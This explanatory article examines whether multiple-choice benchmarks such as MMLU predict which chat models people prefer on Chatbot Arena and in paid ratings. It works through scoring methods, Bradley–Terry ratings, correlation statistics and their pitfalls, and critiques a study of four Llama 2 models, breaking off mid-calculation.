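# Do multiple-choice benchmarks predict which chat models people prefer?

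## What benchmark scores and preference ratings measure

Chat models are programs, such as ChatGPT, that answer people's questions in conversation. Developers compare them in two main ways. They can run a multiple-choice benchmark, a fixed set of questions with listed options and one correct answer each, and have a computer count the right answers. Or they can show people answers from different models, ask which they prefer, and turn the choices into a numerical preference rating for each model. Asking people is slow and expensive. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) notes that researchers therefore often use multiple-choice tests as a cheaper substitute while they are still training a model, and treat a rise in accuracy as a sign that people will like the result. This works only if models with higher benchmark scores also tend to have higher preference ratings. They may not, because people can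 prefer an answer without knowing whether it is correct.

### Scoring a multiple-choice question

The best-known benchmark of this kind is MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding). In *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) assembled 15,908 questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law and medicine. Students gathered the questions by hand from free online sources such as practice exams. Every question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%. Non-specialists on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, scored 34.5%, and Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that experts would score about 89.8%.

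One MMLU question asks how glucose gets into a muscle cell. The correct answer, A, is a set of protein transporters called GLUT4. The other three options involve insulin, an enzyme and a different transporter. To answer, a language model reads a text, the prompt, and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The prompt here ends with "Answer:". In an invented example, a model gives 40% to the word "The", 25% to the letter A, 15% to B, 6% to C and 4% to D, and spreads the rest over other tokens.

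Under probability scoring, the marking program compares only the probabilities of the four answer letters. A has the highest, so the model earns the point. Under generation scoring, the model writes a response and the program searches it for a letter. This model's most likely first word is "The", so it starts a sentence. A strict program that accepts only a single letter marks this response to the same question wrong, even if the sentence goes on to name GLUT4.

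How much the marking method matters depends on the model and on the details of the method. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* compared three marking programs on identical MMLU questions. LLaMA-65B, a 2023 model from Meta, scored 63.6% when marked by the probability it gave each answer letter and 63.7% when marked by the letter it generated, but only 48.8% with a third program, which compared the probabilities of the complete answers, including both letter and wording. The third program also put Falcon-40B ahead of LLaMA-65B, which led by a wide margin under the other two.

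Companies that sell access to a model over the internet often withhold its token probabilities, which rules out probability scoring. Mai and Liang (2024), in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, gave this as their reason for switching HELM, Stanford's evaluation suite, to scoring the answer letter a model generates. Anthropic's Claude 3 models then replied in full sentences, so Mai and Liang added an instruction to answer with a single letter. HELM's scores differed from the developers' own by up to five percentage points. Two published figures for "MMLU accuracy" may therefore come from different, though closely related, measurements.

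### Worked examples, base models and chat models

A zero-shot prompt contains an instruction and the question. A few-shot prompt first shows the model a few solved questions; MMLU conventionally uses five from the same subject. The examples show what form the answer should take. After five questions that each end in "Answer:" and a letter, the model is much more likely to continue with a letter than with "The". In the original MMLU tests, the largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, got 37.7% right zero-shot and 43.9% few-shot. Few-shot scores remain common. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026), for example, analyses five-shot MMLU answers from 4,272 models.

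The convention of putting solved problems before a benchmark question, called few-shot prompting, dates from a time when researchers mostly tested base models. A base model has been through only the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text, so it may continue a question with more questions. Post-training on example conversations and human judgements of answers turns it into a chat model that replies to what a person has asked. Chatbot users seldom begin by pasting in five solved problems, which is one reason to doubt that few-shot scores predict how well a model does in conversation.

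### From a vote to a rating

Most public data on preference come from Chatbot Arena, a free website that opened in spring 2023. LMSYS, a group of researchers from Berkeley, Stanford and three other universities, founded it (*The Leaderboard Illusion*, 2025). The site was later renamed LMArena and then Arena. By 2026 Arena, now a company, counted more than 82 million votes across its whole platform.

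A visitor to Arena might ask for a polite letter to a landlord about a broken boiler. The site sends the request to two models and shows their letters side by side, labelled only Model A and Model B. The visitor can ask for changes or vote at once. During the period that Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, visitors had four voting options: A is better, B is better, tie, and both are bad. The models' names appear after the vote, and according to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast once the names are visible do not count towards the rankings.

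Visitors choose their own questions and judge the answers by whatever standard comes to mind, with no answer key. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) asked for comparisons instead of marks because they thought a large crowd was unlikely to apply one marking scheme consistently. By January 2024 they had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users on some 50 models, or around 8,000 votes per model, and 77% of the conversations were in English.

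The vote for the boiler letter joins this record as one win and one loss. To get ratings out of the record, the site fits a Bradley–Terry model, which gives every chat model a single strength and assumes that only the difference between two strengths matters. If models A and B have strengths a and b, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

Two models of equal strength each have a one-half probability of winning. The fitting program finds the strengths that make the whole record of votes most probable. When it introduced this method, LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) counted a tie as half a win and half a loss. The site had previously used the Elo system from chess, which updates ratings after each game and gives recent games more weight. That suits players who improve, but most chat models don't change after release, so the order of the votes should not affect their ratings.

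Adding the same constant to every strength changes no prediction, so the zero point is arbitrary. Leaderboards rescale the strengths into rounder numbers. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, describe the usual scale in their analysis of Compar:IA, a French government voting site that works in the same way as Chatbot Arena. They multiply each strength by 400/ln 10 and set the average rating at 1000. A gap of 400 points then means odds of ten to one, and in general

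P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

A model rated 100 points higher should win about 64% of the time, since 1/(1 + 10^(−100/400)) is about 0.64. In December 2023, GPT-4-Turbo was rated 1217 on Chatbot Arena and Claude 2.1 was rated 1118, so Claude would be expected to win more than a third of their match-ups, counting each tie as half a win. A 20-point lead gives an expected win rate of 53%, an advantage a single user would hardly notice.

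The formula also predicts the results of matchups that few people have judged. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, it predicts that A beats C 76% of the time, even if no one has compared the two directly. But it assumes that one number can describe a model. Two models can have equal ratings whether they split every kind of request evenly or one wins on poems and loses on code.

Preference ratings are also relative, so they rank models without showing whether either answer was good. Chen and colleagues examined 1.26 million votes, cast between May 2023 and August 2024, on pairs of models that had not changed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month as users became harder to please. But among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024.

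### Paid raters

Developers also hire people to judge answers, often on a scale from 1 to 7. Raters may grade one answer on its own or record how strongly they prefer one of two answers, with 4 as the midpoint. Averaging the grades gives each model a score. The developer chooses the prompts and writes the instructions, which nobody controls on a voting site, and can tell raters to check facts or ignore length.

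The two methods also record different information. A narrow preference and an overwhelming one both count as a single win on Chatbot Arena, while a 7-point scale can distinguish them. But one rater's 5 may be another's 6, and the drift that Chen and colleagues found could affect any absolute grades collected over a long period. Studies with paid raters and studies with crowd votes can therefore reach different answers about the same benchmark even if both were done correctly.

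Human judgement is noisy even when the judges are carefully chosen. For *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) recruited 58 judges, mostly graduate students, to compare answers to MT-Bench, a set of 80 open-ended questions, each with a follow-up. Two judges picked the same winner 81% of the time when neither called a tie, but agreed only 63% of the time when ties were included.

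### Three ways to measure agreement

To test whether accuracy predicts preference, researchers measure both for several models and compute a correlation. The three common correlation coefficients all range from −1 to 1. An example with five invented models shows how they differ.

| Model | Benchmark accuracy | Preference rating | Rank by accuracy | Rank by rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 85% | 1100 | 1 | 3 |
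| Birch | 80% | 1150 | 2 | 1 |
| Cedar | 75% | 1090 | 3 | 4 |
| Elm | 70% | 1110 | 4 | 2 |
| Fir | 45% | 950 | 5 | 5 |

Pearson correlation measures how closely the points follow a straight line. The mean accuracy is 71 and the mean rating is 1080. Each model contributes its difference from the mean accuracy times its difference from the mean rating: Ash 14 × 20 = 280, Birch 9 × 70 = 630, Cedar 4 × 10 = 40, Elm −1 × 30 = −30, and Fir −26 × −130 = 3,380. These products add up to 4,300. The sums of the squared differences are 970 for accuracy and 23,200 for rating. The correlation is 4,300 divided by √(970 × 23,200), or about 4,744, which gives 0.91.

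Spearman correlation uses only the ranks. The differences between the two rank columns are 2, 1, 1, 2 and 0, and their squares sum to 10. With n models and no tied ranks, the formula is 1 − 6 × (sum of squares) / (n(n² − 1)), which gives 1 − 60/120 = 0.50.

Kendall correlation compares models in pairs, and five models make ten pairs. The more accurate model has the higher rating in seven pairs and the lower rating in three, so the correlation is (7 − 3)/10 = 0.40. This is perhaps the easiest of the three to use, because a developer who always picked the more accurate of two models would pick the better-liked one seven times in ten.

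The same small table therefore yields a correlation of 0.91, 0.50 or 0.40. The high Pearson figure comes mostly from Fir, which is far behind on both measures and so contributes 3,380 of the 4,300 in the sum. Among the other four models, accuracy is a poor predictor of rating.

### Why the question arose in 2023

After ChatGPT's success, dozens of teams trained open base models to converse. Stanford's Alpaca and LMSYS's Vicuna, for example, both started from Meta's LLaMA. The teams needed to know which model was best, but no program could grade open-ended replies. *Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Sheng and colleagues, 2023), the blog post that introduced the site of that name in May, proposed ranking models by pairwise votes. Its first table ranked nine models using 4,700 votes.

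In June, the MT-Bench paper made the sharper claim that users strongly prefer chat models to the base models they are built from, yet benchmarks such as MMLU cannot effectively distinguish the two. Its opening example uses an MMLU question about the effect of the US Federal Reserve buying bonds. LLaMA-13B, a base model, and Vicuna-13B, the chat model made from it, both answered correctly that the money supply grows. When asked next how this affects daily life, LLaMA repeated its point about the money supply, while Vicuna discussed interest rates, inflation and jobs. GPT-4, acting as judge, called Vicuna's reply accurate, but Vicuna had suggested that the purchases could raise mortgage rates, when buying bonds normally lowers them. The example supports the claim that test scores and preference differ, but it also unintentionally shows that a well-liked answer can be wrong.

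The figures in the paper support a narrower claim than the one in its introduction. LLaMA-13B scored 47.0% on MMLU, Alpaca-13B 48.1% and Vicuna-13B 52.1%. Their ratings in the first Chatbot Arena table follow the same order, at 932, 1008 and 1169. But only five points of accuracy separate LLaMA from Vicuna, while the 237-point rating gap implies that Vicuna would win about 80% of the time. A smaller Vicuna, with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and trained on only about 3,000 selected conversations, scored lower than LLaMA-13B on MMLU, at 37.3%, but higher on MT-Bench, at 5.95 out of 10 against 2.61. However, those MT-Bench grades came from GPT-4. Zheng and colleagues had shown that GPT-4 usually agrees with human judges, but no person graded this comparison.

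In *SuperCLUE*, a Chinese study from July 2023, Xu, Li and colleagues calculated a correlation between multiple-choice scores and user preferences, and collected 9,900 votes on their own voting site. They also wrote open-ended questions in ten categories and turned 300 of them into four-option questions, with GPT-3.5 drafting the options and people correcting them. Seven of the eight Chinese models they tested scored between 55% and 61% on the multiple-choice version. The same seven models' win rates (ties included) varied much more on the open-ended originals, from 29% to 65%, with GPT-4 as judge.

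Multiple-choice accuracy had a Pearson correlation of 0.795 with the users' votes, but Xu and colleagues reported that this correlation was not significant. They concluded that closed-ended questions alone do not reflect what users prefer. Scores on open-ended questions with a follow-up had a correlation of 0.90. A roughly equal mix of those scores and multiple-choice accuracy reached 0.94, though Xu and colleagues chose the weights that best fit the same votes.

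The correlation of 0.795 fell short of significance because it rests on very few models, not because it is low. The published scores reproduce it exactly with the five Chinese models on the voting site, and with five models a correlation must exceed about 0.88 to be significant at the 5% level. The results include both scores for two more models, Claude Instant and RWKV-world-7B, and adding them lowers the correlation to 0.40 because of RWKV. RWKV got 19.7% on the multiple-choice questions, which is worse than guessing and may mean that it often failed to reply with a letter at all. Yet users judged it equal to or better than its opponent in 80% of its battles.

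## What a correlation across models can show

SuperCLUE reports a correlation of 0.795 based on only five chat models, although it collected 9,900 votes. Each model contributes one benchmark score and one preference rating, so it counts as a single observation however many people voted on it. Extra votes make a rating more precise. With about 8,000 votes, a win rate near 50% has a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of roughly half a percentage point, or about four rating points. But even with precise ratings for five models, we can infer little about whether a sixth would follow the same pattern.

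### Sample size and confidence intervals

A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true correlations that fit reasonably well with the observed one. Statisticians usually calculate it with the Fisher transformation, which converts a correlation r into

z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r))

Chance errors in z follow roughly a bell curve, with a standard error of 1/√(n − 3) for n models. The interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below z to 1.96 above it, and r = (e^(2z) − 1)/(e^(2z) + 1) converts each end back into a correlation.

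For four models with a correlation of 0.90, z is 1.47 and its standard error is 1. The interval in z runs from −0.49 to 3.43, which corresponds to a correlation between −0.45 and 0.998. For 17 models with a correlation of 0.72, the standard error is 0.27 and the interval for the correlation runs from 0.37 to 0.89. The result from 17 models is much stronger evidence that accuracy and preference rise together, even though its correlation is lower.

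| Observed correlation | Number of models | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 4 | −0.45 to 0.998 |
| 0.795 (SuperCLUE) | 5 | −0.29 to 0.99 |
| 0.72 | 17 | 0.37 to 0.89 |
| 0.72 | 100 | 0.61 to 0.80 |

The method is designed for Pearson correlations and is only approximate for rank correlations, but those need just as many models. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) puts the standard error of a rank correlation at about 0.27 for 15 models when the true value is near zero. A study of that size can do little more than distinguish strong agreement from none.

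These intervals also assume that the models are independent, which they rarely are. Several versions of Llama share training data and methods, so another version adds less information than a model from another company. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) compared 56 benchmarks on 53 models from 31 families. To account for similarities within families, they estimated uncertainty by resampling whole families instead of individual models.

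Very small samples can also produce high correlations by chance. If two measures are unrelated and both follow bell curves, then with four models every correlation from −1 to 1 is equally likely, and one unrelated benchmark in twenty will reach 0.90 or more. Among 160 such benchmarks, the number in a well-known comparison of four Llama 2 models, about eight should reach 0.90 on average. Because benchmark scores tend to rise and fall together, the actual number could be zero or several dozen.

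Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) had a milder version of this problem in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, where they used benchmark scores to predict the length of the tasks a model can complete. Scores on one mathematics benchmark explained 97% of the variation in task length, while the median for the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 62%. They cautioned that the 97% figure was based on only about ten models.

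Perlitz, Gera and colleagues (2024), in *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?*, measured the effect of sample size by drawing different sets of models and recalculating the agreement between benchmarks. With the smallest sets, the Kendall correlation for a typical pair of benchmarks had a standard deviation of nearly 0.25. The correlation between MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena ranged from about 0.65 to 0.99, depending on the models chosen. They advise using at least ten models, preferably more, and picking them at random from the whole range of ability.

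### Comparing models of similar ability

The range of ability matters as much as the number of models. In the invented example with Ash, Birch, Cedar, Elm and Fir, the Pearson correlation was 0.91, but it drops to 0.15 without Fir, the weak model. Statisticians call this effect range restriction. A correlation falls when the sample contains only similar cases, even if the underlying relationship is the same.

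Suppose that across a large, varied group of models, accuracy has a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, ratings have a standard deviation of 100 points, and the two correlate at 0.80. Each extra percentage point of accuracy then goes with about 5.3 extra rating points (0.80 × 100/15). The variation in ratings that accuracy doesn't explain has a standard deviation of 100 × √(1 − 0.80²) = 60 points.

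If we include only models of similar ability, the standard deviation of their accuracy is 6 points, or 40% of the original. Each point of accuracy still corresponds to 5.3 rating points, so accuracy now produces a spread of 32 rating points, while the unexplained spread is still 60. The total spread is √(32² + 60²) = 68, and the correlation is 32/68, or 0.47.

Real benchmarks behave this way. When Perlitz and colleagues chose models that were adjacent in the rankings, benchmarks agreed less than they did on the same number of models chosen at random, and the difference was largest in small groups. Benchmarks almost never agreed on the top three. A developer choosing between two late versions of the same model is also comparing models that are close together, so a correlation from a study that included both tiny and frontier models will overstate the benchmark's usefulness for that choice.

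### Noise and saturation

Chance errors in either measure also lower a correlation. The standard formula is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of accuracy × reliability of ratings)

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores between models that reflects real differences. A benchmark's reliability depends on its number of questions. In an example from *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), the score of a model that gets half of 164 questions right has a standard error of 4 percentage points. With 14,000 questions, the error would be about 0.4 points.

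Noise lowers the correlation more when the models' scores are close together. In the example above, an error of 4 points would cut the correlation from 0.80 to 0.77 if the spread were 15 points, but from 0.47 to 0.39 if the spread were 6. These figures somewhat overstate the loss, because a hard set of questions tends to lower every model's score together without changing their order. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends comparing models question by question so that this shared difficulty cancels out.

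*Signal and Noise* (2025) tested 465 models on 30 benchmarks. For each benchmark, it divided the spread of scores between models by how much a single model's score fluctuated during training. The higher a benchmark's ratio, the more likely its ranking of small models was to hold for large ones.

Ratings also contain noise, and it matters most at the top of a leaderboard, where the gaps are small. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) found that removing 29 of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes changed which models came first. The researchers searched for the most influential votes, so losing 29 at random would rarely have this effect. The result shows how close the leading models were, but it is weak evidence about the order of models that are far apart.

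Benchmarks also distinguish less well between models when they become too easy. Ho and colleagues describe a model's score as an S-shaped function of its ability, steep in the middle and flat at both ends. On the simplest such curve, one unit of extra ability raises a score from 50% to 73% in the middle, but only from 98.2% to 99.3% near the top. People may still notice that improvement in conversation. A very hard benchmark has the same problem with weak and middling models, which all score close to zero.

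Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when its best models' scores are too close to tell apart and near the highest level yet reached. They compared the gap between the first- and fifth-ranked models with the expected noise, and found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 benchmarks. That count depends heavily on how they estimated noise. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating, they treated a test of 10,000 questions as if it had 100, which makes the standard error ten times larger. Using the real number of questions barely changed the ranking of benchmarks by saturation, but only 18% stayed in the same category.

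### Size and release date

Newer models usually score higher on benchmarks than older ones, and larger models higher than smaller ones. If people also prefer newer and larger models, accuracy and preference will correlate even if neither affects the other, because age and size are confounders that affect both.

Suppose accuracy and preference ratings each have a correlation of 0.80 with release date. Date alone would then produce a correlation of 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64 between accuracy and ratings. If the observed correlation between the two is 0.80, the correlation among models released at the same time is (0.80 − 0.64)/(1 − 0.64), or 0.44.

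Two studies have estimated how much of the agreement between benchmarks comes from such trends. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, used the scores of 4,395 models on 19 multiple-choice tasks. The average Spearman correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48 after Kearns subtracted the score predicted from each model's number of parameters. For some pairs of tasks, the correlation became slightly negative.

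Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, did the same for release date, with 19 models and five benchmarks. Release date accounted for between 47% and 72% of the variation in each benchmark's scores. After he removed the trend, the benchmarks still had an average correlation of 0.71. Krakauer gives the average before the adjustment as 0.82, but he reports the same figure for a different set of eight benchmarks. His other results imply about 0.87 for these five, so the drop was probably larger than he reports.

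The research group Epoch AI calculated Spearman correlations between each pair of benchmarks that had at least five models in common, from a set of 17 benchmarks by one count on its page and 15 by another. The median correlation was 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for those in different categories, so scores correlated almost as strongly across categories as within them.

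Epoch AI's newsletter warns that wide time spans inflate these correlations, because models released years apart differ on almost any task. One benchmark in the set covers models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and nearly any test would rank those two in the same order. Another covers only models released since December 2024, whose rankings can differ more from one benchmark to another.

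Whether confounding matters depends on the decision. Someone choosing between a 2023 model and a 2026 model can rely on a correlation that comes mostly from release date, because those two models also differ in release date. A developer comparing two versions of the same size, trained in the same month, needs the correlation that remains after controlling for size and date.

### A shared general ability

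Even after these adjustments, models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Psychologists have known of a similar pattern in people since 1904, when Charles Spearman proposed that a single general ability underlies scores on different mental tests. Researchers look for a similar general factor in models by finding the one number per model that best accounts for all its scores. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), one factor explained 75% of the variation in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks. The index behind Epoch AI's capability rankings uses the same idea. Ho and colleagues fitted it to 179 models and 38 benchmarks, giving each model one ability level and each benchmark one difficulty level.

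A general factor would explain how a multiple-choice benchmark can predict votes on Chatbot Arena without resembling anything that users ask there. A model with enough training to identify, from four options, the protein that carries glucose into a muscle cell has usually also had enough to write a good letter to a landlord. If accuracy correlates with general ability at 0.90, and ratings correlate with it at 0.80, accuracy and ratings will correlate at 0.72 even if they have nothing else in common.

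The prediction then fails whenever something changes the ratings but not general ability. Post-training can do this. For example, Vicuna-13B was rated 237 points higher than LLaMA-13B but was only five points more accurate on MMLU. The prediction can also fail if a developer trains a model on questions like those in the benchmark, which may raise its accuracy without making it better at other tasks, such as writing letters.

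The factor only summarises correlations. It could reflect one underlying skill, or many separate skills that all improve with more data and computing power. Krakauer suggests that the factor has weakened since September 2024, as companies began to build models that specialise in reasoning. The average correlation between four benchmarks was 0.90 among models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 0.43 among models from the period since September 2024. But the later figure comes from four models, too few to establish a decline.

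Desai and colleagues found further support for a common factor, since model rankings agreed about as well between knowledge and reasoning benchmarks as within each type. But they also found a limit to it. Benchmarks agreed more when they shared a scoring method, and this mattered more than whether they were meant to test the same thing. Benchmarks that used a language model to grade free-form answers formed a group largely separate from the rest. Voters also judge free-form answers, so preference ratings may reflect differences between models that no multiple-choice benchmark can detect.

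### Predicting a ranking, a rating or a winner

Developers use benchmarks to make several kinds of prediction, some much harder than others. The easiest is a rough ranking of many models. If accuracy and ratings both follow bell curves, the more accurate of two randomly chosen models has the higher rating with probability ½ + arcsin(r)/π, where r is the correlation between accuracy and rating. This probability is about 80% when r is 0.80 and 66% when r is 0.47.

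Predicting the rating itself is harder. In the earlier example, with a correlation of 0.80, the unexplained part of a rating had a standard deviation of 60 points. A model with a predicted rating of 1150 could therefore have an actual rating anywhere from about 1030 to 1270. Against an opponent rated 1150, it would win about a third of its match-ups if its rating were 1030 and about two thirds if it were 1270.

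The larger the gap in accuracy between two models, the more likely the more accurate one is to have the higher rating. On the same assumptions, the chance is 97% with a 30-point lead in accuracy, 83% with a 15-point lead and 57% with a 3-point lead. *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (2025) reports a similar pattern within benchmarks, where a small selection of questions more often ranks two models in the same order as the full set when the models are far apart.

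Rank correlations can hide this weakness, as *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) showed. The paper introduced an automatic test called Arena-Hard-Auto and compared it and MT-Bench with Chatbot Arena's ranking of 20 leading models. Both tests use a language model to judge open-ended answers, so neither is multiple-choice. MT-Bench's Spearman correlation with the human ranking was 89.9%, not far below Arena-Hard-Auto's 93.2%.

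Li and colleagues then calculated confidence agreement, which takes the uncertainty of each score into account. A pair of models scores 1 if the test and the human votes both separate the two clearly and in the same order, −1 if they separate them clearly in opposite orders, and 0 if either fails to separate them clearly. The average was 90.9% for Arena-Hard-Auto. For MT-Bench, the paper's text gives 22.6%, but its results table gives 26.6% and lists 22.6% as the share of pairs that MT-Bench could separate. Either way, MT-Bench left most pairs undecided. A share of 22.6% is 43 of the 190 possible pairs, whereas Chatbot Arena's votes separated 163.

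MT-Bench had low confidence agreement, but its Kendall correlation of 64.2% implies that it ordered about 82% of model pairs the same way voters did. With only 80 questions and their follow-ups, its scores were too noisy to show which of those orderings to trust. A multiple-choice benchmark with thousands of questions, by contrast, can separate two models with great confidence and still rank them in a different order than people do.

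Even a perfect prediction of two models' ratings would not give the exact odds that voters prefer one to the other. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) examined 1.8 million Chatbot Arena votes and found that votes between versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. The proposed explanation is that near-copies give such similar answers that voters judge them on the few details that differ. Correcting for this hardly changed the leaderboard's order but did change the odds between a new version and the one it replaces.

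## Four Llama 2 chat models against 160 benchmarks

Models from one family usually share a developer, a release date and most of their training data, so comparing them removes several confounders. In *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues (2025) compared the scores of Meta's four Llama 2 chat models, which have 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters, on 160 benchmarks with the judgements of 2,104 paid raters. They concluded that most of the benchmarks correlate strongly with what people prefer. The study collected many ratings but covered only four models.

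### How the raters scored the models

The prompts covered safety and everyday uses of a chatbot, such as factual questions, writing, code, reasoning and recommendations. One was a question about how to make minestrone soup, and another was a request for a friendlier way to tell someone to stop parking in the writer's space. For the longer samples, people other than the raters held conversations of 3 to 15 turns with the models.

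Raters compared each Llama model with GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, and never with another Llama model. They saw one answer from each and rated their preference from 1 (strongly prefer Llama) to 7 (strongly prefer GPT-3.5). Schaeffer and colleagues chose GPT-3.5 for every comparison because it was capable, cheap and stable. At least three people judged each comparison, across 11,291 single-turn and 2,081 multi-turn samples. The researchers averaged the ratings and reversed the scale, so a higher human score means raters liked the Llama model more.

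Individual raters often disagree on such tasks. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced the models, reports Meta's own ratings on a 7-point helpfulness scale. Agreement between raters ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, depending on which models they were comparing, on a statistic where 1 means full agreement. It was lowest for closely matched pairs, such as the largest Llama 2 model and GPT-3.5. Averaging over many samples removes much of this noise from a model's overall score, but less from its score in one small category.

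Each model received a human score in 55 categories, some of which overlap, such as "Math", "Mathematical Reasoning" and "Reasoning (math / problem-solving)". The 160 benchmark scores also overlap, because they come from 27 collections of tests. For example, 57 scores come from MMLU, one per subject, and four come from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, each using a different marking rule. At least half of the scores come from multiple-choice tests. The others include tests of programming, summarising and short written answers.

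The results form two tables with four columns, one per model. The first has 160 rows of benchmark scores, and the second has 55 rows of human scores. Schaeffer and colleagues correlated every row of the first table with every row of the second, which gives 8,800 correlations, each calculated from four pairs of numbers. They did this with Pearson, Spearman and Kendall correlations and found similar patterns.

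### Which categories and benchmarks agreed

When the researchers averaged scores over broad areas, such as factual questions or writing, benchmarks and human judgements correlated strongly in every area. All but five of the narrower categories showed the same pattern. Human judgements in adversarial dishonesty, adversarial harmfulness and safety correlated negatively with most benchmarks. Those in open question answering and language assistance, which includes help with grammar and vocabulary, hardly correlated with the benchmarks.

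Schaeffer and colleagues offer two possible explanations for the negative correlations. More capable models may break safety rules more easily, or safety benchmarks may be poor. For the second, they cite research on whether such benchmarks measure safety or general capability. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* describes a meta-analysis in which around half of the safety benchmarks examined correlated highly with general capability. But a safety benchmark that measured general capability would correlate positively with MMLU, so this doesn't explain a negative correlation. The safety scores in Schaeffer and colleagues' study also came from human raters, not from a benchmark.

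The first explanation is possible, but the correlation does not measure how large the decline was. Human scores of 5.03, 5.02, 5.01 and 5.00 correlate just as strongly with model size as scores of 5, 4, 3 and 2. In Meta's safety tests with about 2,000 adversarial prompts, Touvron and colleagues found low rates of unsafe answers at every size. Those tests counted violations, whereas Schaeffer's raters compared answers with GPT-3.5's, so the two results needn't match. Still, small differences between four fairly safe models could produce a strongly negative correlation.

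The researchers suggest that the field may need new benchmarks for language assistance and open question answering. The result for open questions surprised them because their benchmarks included OpenBookQA, but despite its name, OpenBookQA is a multiple-choice test of elementary science. Another possible explanation for both categories is that all four models handle the tasks about equally well. Their human scores would then differ mostly by chance, and no benchmark would predict the differences.

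The benchmarks with the highest average correlation across all the human categories included:

- six MMLU subjects: nutrition, human aging, sociology, public relations, moral scenarios and college computer science
- word sorting, logical deduction and reasoning about coloured objects, all from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks
- tests of common sense (HellaSwag, PIQA and CommonSenseQA), school science (ARC), reading (RACE, QuAC and DROP) and general knowledge (Natural Questions and TriviaQA).

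The weakest were ETHOS (hate speech detection), Kth Sentence, OpenBookQA, COPA and SIQA (both everyday reasoning), most of SciBench (university-level science problems), and most of Inverse Scaling.

Resisting Correction, an Inverse Scaling task, had the second-highest correlation. It tests whether a model follows instructions that go against its usual behavior, such as an instruction to repeat a sentence without fixing its mistakes. Schaeffer and colleagues think the correlation is high because users value models that follow instructions. That is plausible, but they looked for the explanation after seeing the ranking, and the results for nutrition and word sorting are harder to explain.

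Model size also explains part of the list. Most human scores in this study rose with model size, so a benchmark whose scores fall or fluctuate as models grow will correlate poorly with human scores, whatever skill it tests. Inverse Scaling consists of tasks on which larger models had done worse than smaller ones. SciBench may have been too hard for all four models, leaving only small, erratic differences between them. The ranking of benchmarks could therefore largely reflect how steadily scores on each one rise from 7 to 70 billion parameters.

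### How much agreement chance can produce

Four models can be ranked in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 orders. If human preference were unrelated to a benchmark, the human scores would be equally likely to produce any of them. One order matches the benchmark's exactly and one reverses it. A two-sided test counts both, so even perfect agreement has a p-value of 2/24, or 8.3%. This is above the customary 5% threshold, so no rank correlation across only four models can be statistically significant.

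Slightly weaker agreement is common by chance. Four of the 24 possible orders, or one in six, give a Spearman correlation of 0.80 or more: the exact order and the three that swap one neighbouring pair. With four models, a Pearson correlation above 0.95 passes the 5% threshold, but the usual test assumes that the scores follow bell curves, and four points are too few to check that.

The 8,800 correlations are mostly positive, but they all use the same four models, so their number is weaker evidence against chance than it may seem. Suppose 140 of the benchmarks and 50 of the human scores rise steadily with model size. Pairing each of those benchmarks with each of those scores gives 7,000 positive correlations, but they follow from only 190 facts, each of the form "larger Llama 2 models do better at this". None of those facts shows whether people would prefer the model with the higher benchmark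 score if two models were the same size.

Schaeffer and colleagues also looked for human categories that no benchmark correlated with, positively or negatively. They found none, which they call promising. Random numbers in place of benchmark scores would almost certainly give the same result. With four models, an unrelated benchmark has a 5% chance of a correlation of 0.90 or higher, and a 5% chance of −0.90 or lower. The probability that 160 independent benchmarks would all fall between those values is 0.9^160, or about one in 20 million. Overlap between real benchmarks raises that probability, but a search through 160 candidates will still nearly always find a few that fit four points well.

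### Why the analysis found three dimensions

The researchers then looked for structure in their table of correlations using singular value decomposition, which breaks a table into simple patterns and gives each a weight, called its singular value. They found three non-zero singular values, the most the method can find with four models. They nevertheless took this to mean that three underlying dimensions account for the correlations, and gave the dimensions meanings such as general ability and safety.

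The reason lies in how a correlation works. Touvron and colleagues give the MMLU accuracy of the four Llama 2 base models as 45.3%, 54.8%, 62.6% and 68.9%. The average is 57.9, and the differences from it are

−12.6, −3.1, 4.7, 11.0

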